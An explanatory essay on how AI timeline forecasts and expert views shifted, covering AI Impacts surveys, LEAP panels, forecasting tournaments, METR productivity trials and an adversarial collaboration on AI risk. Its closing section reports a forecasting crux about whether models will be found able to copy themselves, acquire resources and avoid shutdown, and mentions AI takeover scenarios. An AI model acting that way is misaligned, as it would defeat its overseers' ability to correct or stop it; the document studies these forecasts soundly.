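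Suppose three researchers each think the chance of HLMI arriving is the same every year, but their 50% dates are 10, 20 and 200 years away. The average of their probabilities that HLMI has arrived reaches 50% between 25 and 26 years from now. If the third researcher decides that HLMI will never arrive, the average takes 29 years to reach 50%. The median of the three researchers' 50% dates is 20 years away in both cases.

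Zhang and colleagues preferred a method closer to the middle researcher's view, so they built the group forecast from the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve. Their method puts the midpoint for the 2016 answers at 2058, compared with 2061 from averaging. It also gives a steeper curve, which would matter more for estimating the chance of HLMI within ten years than for finding the midpoint.

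The 50% dates for distant events depend heavily on the fitted curve. People in the fixed-years group usually gave probabilities for dates up to 50 years away, so if someone gave FAOL less than a 50% chance by the last of those dates, their 50% date comes from extending the curve. The curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually, which some respondents deny. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. AI Impacts made nearly the same calls in 2022 and 2023, so they can't explain much of the shift between those waves, but they are another reason to distrust a date like 2116.

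### Different people in each wave

The median forecast can move without anyone changing their mind, if people with short timelines join the field and people with long ones leave. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, so many respondents can't have been publishing in it in 2016.

Turnover is a weak explanation for the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, because fourteen months is a short time for a profession to change its membership. The added venues made almost no difference, since researchers from the original two conferences gave nearly the same HLMI date as the full sample. Grace and colleagues found the largest demographic divide between people who had taken their first degree in Asia and everyone else, with the first group expecting HLMI 11 years earlier. Even replacing all the other respondents with people from that group would therefore not have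 moved the date by 13 years. Many individuals must have revised their views, though the survey doesn't show which ones or by how much.

The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that this bias is probably small, because the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked up several hundred people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That could affect the timelines, since company staff are more likely to have seen models before release. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. If most respondents work out an answer on the spot, that would help explain why wording affects their answers so much, and why a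 year of headlines might too.

The stable median between 2016 and 2022 is harder to interpret, since individuals could have moved a long way in opposite directions. The only direct evidence comes from a small panel. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 of the 2016 respondents and could match 49 people's answers to the same question in both years. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the broad samples of 2016 and 2019 differed by just two years (2058 and 2060). With so few people the change isn't statistically significant, and a couple of those years are ordinary drift. But it does show that a population's median can be a poor guide to how its members changed their forecasts. In 2022 AI Impacts invited everyone from the 2016 and 2019 surveys to a second matched panel, but the main paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves covers only the broad samples.

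AI Impacts has since published a 2024 wave of its survey, with 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the rest of its headline, so expectations moved earlier again. In 2025, Grace was still describing the results as coming soon. The researchers responded before an AI won olympiad gold and before the coding agents of late 2025 appeared.

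### Milestone forecasts and what happened

The survey also asks about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This shift was much smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI, but most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier.

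One of the larger changes was in when researchers expected AI to be able to write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. According to The Decoder, the expected date moved from about 2038 in the 2022 survey to about 2030 in the 2023 survey.

When researchers were asked again about 18 tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, they gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for only three. Some of this shift is expected, because the forecast date for anything that hasn't happened should move later as time passes. Some of it probably comes from asking people to answer in years from now. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including any that its own staff thought AI could already do. Someone who thinks a task is already feasible can answer "zero years" at the earliest, which is a later calendar year in each survey, so a later date for such a task needn't mean that researchers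 had become more pessimistic.

In 2023 the respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be more likely than not within ten years. The six exceptions were:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world
- replicating a machine-learning paper
- wiring a new house
- carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up for a leading conference
- routinely proving publishable theorems
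- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem

Respondents put the open mathematics problem last of the six, at around 2050. This was later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that does every task better than people would also do mathematics better. Perhaps they thought of the problem as nearly impossible for anyone and of HLMI as matching ordinary workers.

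OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, about 24 years ahead of that forecast. The question specified a solution "without more input from humans". The proof built on two mathematicians' approach, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, but it fits the wording less well because a mathematician worked alongside Claude.

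Researchers' forecasts were more accurate for programming, though probably still too late. In 2023, they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By late 2025, coding agents were already producing whole apps from a short prompt. AI still cannot replace electricians in wiring a house. A general claim that researchers expect AI progress to be too slow therefore obscures how much less accurate they were about mathematics than about most other tasks.

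### The same people nine months later

LEAP avoids the problem of changing samples because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel roughly once a month, each time on a different subject. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. Economists and think tank staff make up more than half of the experts, so the panel isn't comparable with the conference authors in Grace's survey.

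In the first wave of its survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 panelists who took part both times.

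The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average, which started lower, rose by only 0.07. A person could produce a 0.20 rise by moving 20 percentage points of probability from "decade" to "century". That is a noticeable but modest change of opinion for nine months that included the arrival of working coding agents.

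Individually, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on the scale separates electricity from agriculture, so even a change of less than a point could be a substantial revision. The 11% whose forecasts fell are more surprising. Some may have concluded that capable AI changes less in practice than they had expected, which is a reasonable reading of high benchmark scores and struggling AI businesses. Others may just have given a different number to a vague question. The institute could measure how much of the movement is such noise by asking the same people twice within a week or two.

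Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, having started further from where both groups ended up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had, so a larger correction makes sense. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did.

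The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence, defined here as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. Without that assumption the experts' date is later, because an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century reaches 50% overall only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' median answers put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date is nearer 2057.

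This is ten years later than the HLMI date from 2023, even though this system wouldn't have to do physical work. The difference doesn't show that experts' timelines have lengthened, because the institute asked different people a different question, and the answer depended on what a panel would agree about. The institute was also asking this question for the first time, so the change the post documents is in expected impact, despite its title.

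### A year-end forecast nearly reached in May

In the same survey, panelists forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter success rate of 80%. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

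The experts' shorter forecast may have been reasonable even though it quickly went out of date, since Mythos was an unusually large step. Their longer forecast is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But they gave an 8-hour horizon an even chance by 2030, which means doubling only once every two and a half years or more after 2026. METR's 50% time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months.

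The two answers could be consistent if many experts saw a large chance that progress would soon stall. That possibility would hardly affect their forecast for December but would make their date for reaching 8 hours much later. Otherwise, their forecasts followed the recent trend for eight months and then departed from it. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown.

### A question about other people's opinions

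LEAP's first report misinterpreted the answers to one of its survey questions. The institute had described scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that each one best matched reality. For the rapid scenario, the average expert's answer was 23%. The report presented such figures as the probabilities that the scenarios would occur.

The share of experts someone expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise. The probability therefore can't be calculated from the answer.

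After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the report to match the question. It also corrected the forum version of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, where a commenter credited the blogger titotal with a full analysis of the error. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) later argued that the institute's blog summary of Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more confident of AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

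### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Navier–Stokes proof came a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed ten weeks later.

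One early success doesn't refute a 20% forecast for 2030. But if the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of success in the first year is only about 4%, and lower for anyone who expected AI to get steadily better at mathematics. The second proof adds little evidence against the forecast because it isn't independent of the first.

Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel had put the probability of this result by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The result was 2.7 times as probable under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%. An observer who had considered two such forecasters equally reliable should now give the more optimistic one a 73% chance of having the better model of AI progress. The panel's forecasts for 2030 would be a better test, because the success came in 2026, four years before that date rather than fourteen.

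The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 10 of its survey from 16 June to 7 July 2026, after OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture. But the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers life expectancy, economic growth and other possible benefits, and gives no new dates for AGI. The AGI forecasts from April and May came before all of the year's major mathematical results. The institute could now ask the same experts how these results have changed their timelines.

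## Forecasting tournaments scored against outcomes

Forecasts made in contests usually resolve within a few months or years, unlike most answers in the AI Impacts and LEAP surveys. Some contests have run long enough to show who was right and whether those who were wrong did better next time.

### A record set on the day of the deadline

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams), a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the model. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

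| Best score by 30 June 2022 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Progress was slower than they expected on the altered-image benchmark, the only one of the four that tests robustness.

The forecasters' errors are partly excusable because the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who worked without the software limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would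 be above 50% in 2026, and Minerva reached that level in 2022.

Google published the Minerva result on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single deadline can therefore be weak evidence of whether someone understands the pace of progress. The later deadlines are better evidence. In 2021 the same forecasters expected 21% by mid-2023 and 52% by mid-2025, and the best score in mid-2023 was 69.6%.

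Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, also underestimated progress at first. When he saw the forecast of 52% by 2025, he wrote that it seemed wildly high but that he now expected faster progress than before. He had revised in the right direction, although the forecast that persuaded him was itself far too low.

### After the miss

In the summer of 2022 Hypermind took new forecasts for June 2023. They closed on 14 August, six weeks after Minerva, so the forecasters had had time to learn of the miss. The MATH outcome was within their range this time, but the MMLU outcome was again far above it. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls warning in July 2022 that the forecasters' MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

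The forecasters could have made their better forecast on MATH without changing their minds about the speed of progress. In 2021 they had expected the score to rise by about 8 points between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and adding those 8 points to the new record gives 59%. The score actually rose by 19 points. On MMLU, some of them may not have revised their forecasts at all. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post wondered whether forecasts from the previous year had stayed in the average. If so, the group reacted too little because some members weren't paying attention, rather than because they misjudged the evidence.

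Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022 and did well. The MATH outcome was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions, did slightly better. Two questions are too few to establish that someone is a good forecaster, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and that the next record-setting model might have had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

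Sarma and colleagues say that in the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin. Steinhardt based his first-year impression of them on hallway conversations. In the second year he had formal forecasts, his own and those of specialists in a separate tournament, who were not the people he had talked to before and who had money at stake. He suggests that effort and self-selection explain part of the difference. Steinhardt is the only person in this record who clearly improved between rounds.

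### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined teams that mixed superforecasters with experts.

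The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. Rose Hadshar explains that for later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully about 2100, but it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

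| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

No single row proves much, but the four together are stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of each column, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. They clearly weren't independent, because one good language model raises the scores on all three benchmarks. If a single cause produced all four results, their joint probability would be that of the least likely one: 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the results favour the experts' picture of it by a factor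 of about 4 if they share a single cause and about 65 if they are independent. The true factor is probably closer to 4.

In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Many of them were evidently unaware of the Minerva result, which came out shortly before first-stage forecasts were due. They later raised their forecast, and one participant's notes cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but they still gave the eventual outcome only a 9.3% chance. This is probably the tournament's clearest case of people learning of a large miss and revising in the right direction, but not far enough.

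### Accuracy beyond AI

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. This overall result differs from the results on AI because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million.

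In both fields, experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Discounting specialists' enthusiasm would therefore have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. The tie in overall accuracy depends partly on how many questions the institute asked about each field.

Two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. As the institute points out, many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecast of no change does well on those. Such a forecast would have failed badly on MATH,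 so the result doesn't show that assuming no change is a good way to forecast AI. It is better evidence against individual judgement that departs from a trend without a strong reason.

The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero.

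The tournament rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and risk estimates, but a modest link between those estimates and real skill could easily have gone unnoticed. Only a few of the resolved questions were about AI, and luck plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 169 people.

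Accurate forecasts of AI progress may also leave much of the argument about risk unsettled, because a superforecaster could accept the experts' timelines and still give a much lower risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%.

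The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Closer forecasts in 2025

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table's starting scores include o3, which some respondents hadn't seen when they answered.

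| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

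AI Digest's respondents forecast much better than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021. The fairest way to compare them is by how much of the actual improvement they expected. Hypermind's forecasters expected about 13% of the first year's gain on MATH. AI Digest's respondents expected over 90% of the gain on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, about three-quarters on OSWorld and a little over half on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected nearly twice the actual gain.

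Epoch AI looked at respondents' reasons for their forecasts. On Cybench, some judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because hacking skill would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies train hard for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Those were sensible arguments, and Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters should change their views much because of the SWE-bench Verified miss.

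Respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

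The benchmark forecasts came from a different group than the 2021 forecasts, so they don't prove that forecasters had learned from 2021. AI Digest found its respondents mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the AI Impacts respondents did. Such a group might have forecast well in 2021 too. The questions may also have been easier, because forecasters can extend a trend once scores on a benchmark have begun to rise steadily, and MATH had no such trend in 2021.

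Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result counts against the idea that an optimistic crowd simply got lucky.

Finding out whether forecasters learn would require following the same people over several years. A forecaster who does well one year can evidently still underestimate progress the next. The analyst Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her 2026 forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low.

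### When experts expected too much

In 2025 METR collected forecasts and then tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers to work on large, mature software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude models built in, but they could also choose not to use AI.

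| Estimated effect of AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but all of it indicates a slowdown. The experts knew the design of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer. Their forecasts were reasonable given earlier experiments, which had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The experts' figure is about midway between the two. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less here because the developers already knew their projects, the code was large and complicated, and much of the important context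 was unwritten. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

After months of work, the developers had revised their forecast by only 4 percentage points, when matching the measured result would have taken a change of 43. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they weren't poor judges in general. Each had done only about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and tasks vary a lot in length, so no developer could have measured the effect reliably alone. But they had little reason to remain so confident that AI had sped them up.

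METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and its results would have required anyone who concluded from the first trial that AI doesn't help good programmers to revise again. METR (2026) reports that AI cut completion time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The true effect was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

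METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The experts' 38% forecast may therefore have been about a year early, though it was still a bad forecast for the tools METR asked about.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, while METR (2026) reports median estimates that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The value estimates are lower partly because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have learned to distrust their impressions, though METR acknowledges that they may now be too skeptical. In retrospect, the median respondent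 thought AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the difference is a reason to be careful with the larger numbers.

### Where the errors fall

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and overestimated what AI, or technology generally, would do in practice. An older tournament, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI, fits this pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved. The Metaculus forecasts showed no overall bias, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks offset ones that were too high on computing power and the number of research papers. For example, they predicted about 9,600 papers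 on language processing over one year, and there were about 8,100.

One explanation is that a benchmark record is the best result that anyone achieves. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and a forecaster who pictures a typical laboratory will miss this. Practical results more often depend on the slowest step. A developer gains little from code that a model writes in a minute if checking and repairing it takes an hour, and cheap hydrogen requires factories as well as better technology. The same explanation would account for the slow progress on altered images if few groups were working on them, though nobody has tested it on these forecasts. It doesn't fit revenue well, because respondents underestimated revenue by almost half even though it depends on customers finding the products useful.

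Many of the forecasts also relied too heavily on a convenient starting point. AI Digest's respondents extrapolated from an outdated revenue figure, and the experts in METR's study seem to have relied on results from simpler tasks. On Metaculus, the forecast for one image recognition index started close to the eventual answer, then drifted down over months when nobody published a new record. Prieto's notes suggest that forecasters overreacted to the lack of new records, which was weak evidence, whereas forecasters in the same field reacted too little to Minerva.

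Forecasters tended to be too confident, whether their forecasts were too high or too low. Steinhardt thought the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had made good central forecasts for MATH but had given too little probability to higher scores. When the Metaculus forecasts were too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Well-calibrated forecasts would have had four times as many outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

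## Experiments that gave experts new arguments or evidence

Repeated surveys and scored tournaments seldom show why a forecast changed, because months of news pass between answers. A few studies come closer to observing a revision as it happens. In some, researchers had people with opposing views argue and recorded their beliefs before and after. In others, they asked people in advance how a particular result would change their minds. In another case, OpenAI happened to announce o3 in December 2024 while a forecasting survey was open.

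### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly an experiment in changing minds. It had four stages and brought superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the tournament was designed to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people earned bonuses if they both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

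The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They differed most about AI. AI experts gave a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and superforecasters gave 2%. Their estimates of extinction from AI (3% and 0.38%) differed even more in relative terms. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", and even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

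Some participants blamed the tournament's format. One wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies usually took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Many participants may never have had a proper debate, so the tournament is weak evidence that good arguments fail to persuade.

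The payments also did little to encourage people to change their minds about 2100, because they could earn money by learning what the other side thought and predicting its forecasts, without agreeing with it.

Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But if the question format affected them even a little, a superforecaster's move from 0.4% to 0.6% may not reflect any change in belief.

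### Eight weeks in smaller groups

Critics of the tournament, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

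The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give more than 10%. It paid everyone by the hour, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's positions.

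The table shows the probabilities they gave that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
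| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

(A sixth sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.)

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics did not shift in one direction, since their median rose while their mean fell. Little of the concerned group's change can be credited to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One of the others had learned more about how often species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which the definition of catastrophe doesn't include. The sixth gave no reason. There was no comparison group of similar people who spent those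 two months doing something else, so it is impossible to tell how much of even this small change came from argument.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides still disagreed. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours.

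Moving so little can be reasonable. A Bayesian who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't revise when she hears it again, and the people in this project had met many of the arguments before. Newcomers can react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come, and because they answered as soon as the event ended, the newcomers' new opinions may not have lasted. The experts may also have started with estimates too high to rise much.

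Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those researchers often ran new studies together, which gave them fresh evidence, while the AI participants had mostly arguments and forecasts.

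### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute also aimed to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Its staff and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and forecast the best few dozen, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

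The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, a concerned participant and a sceptic, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
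| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

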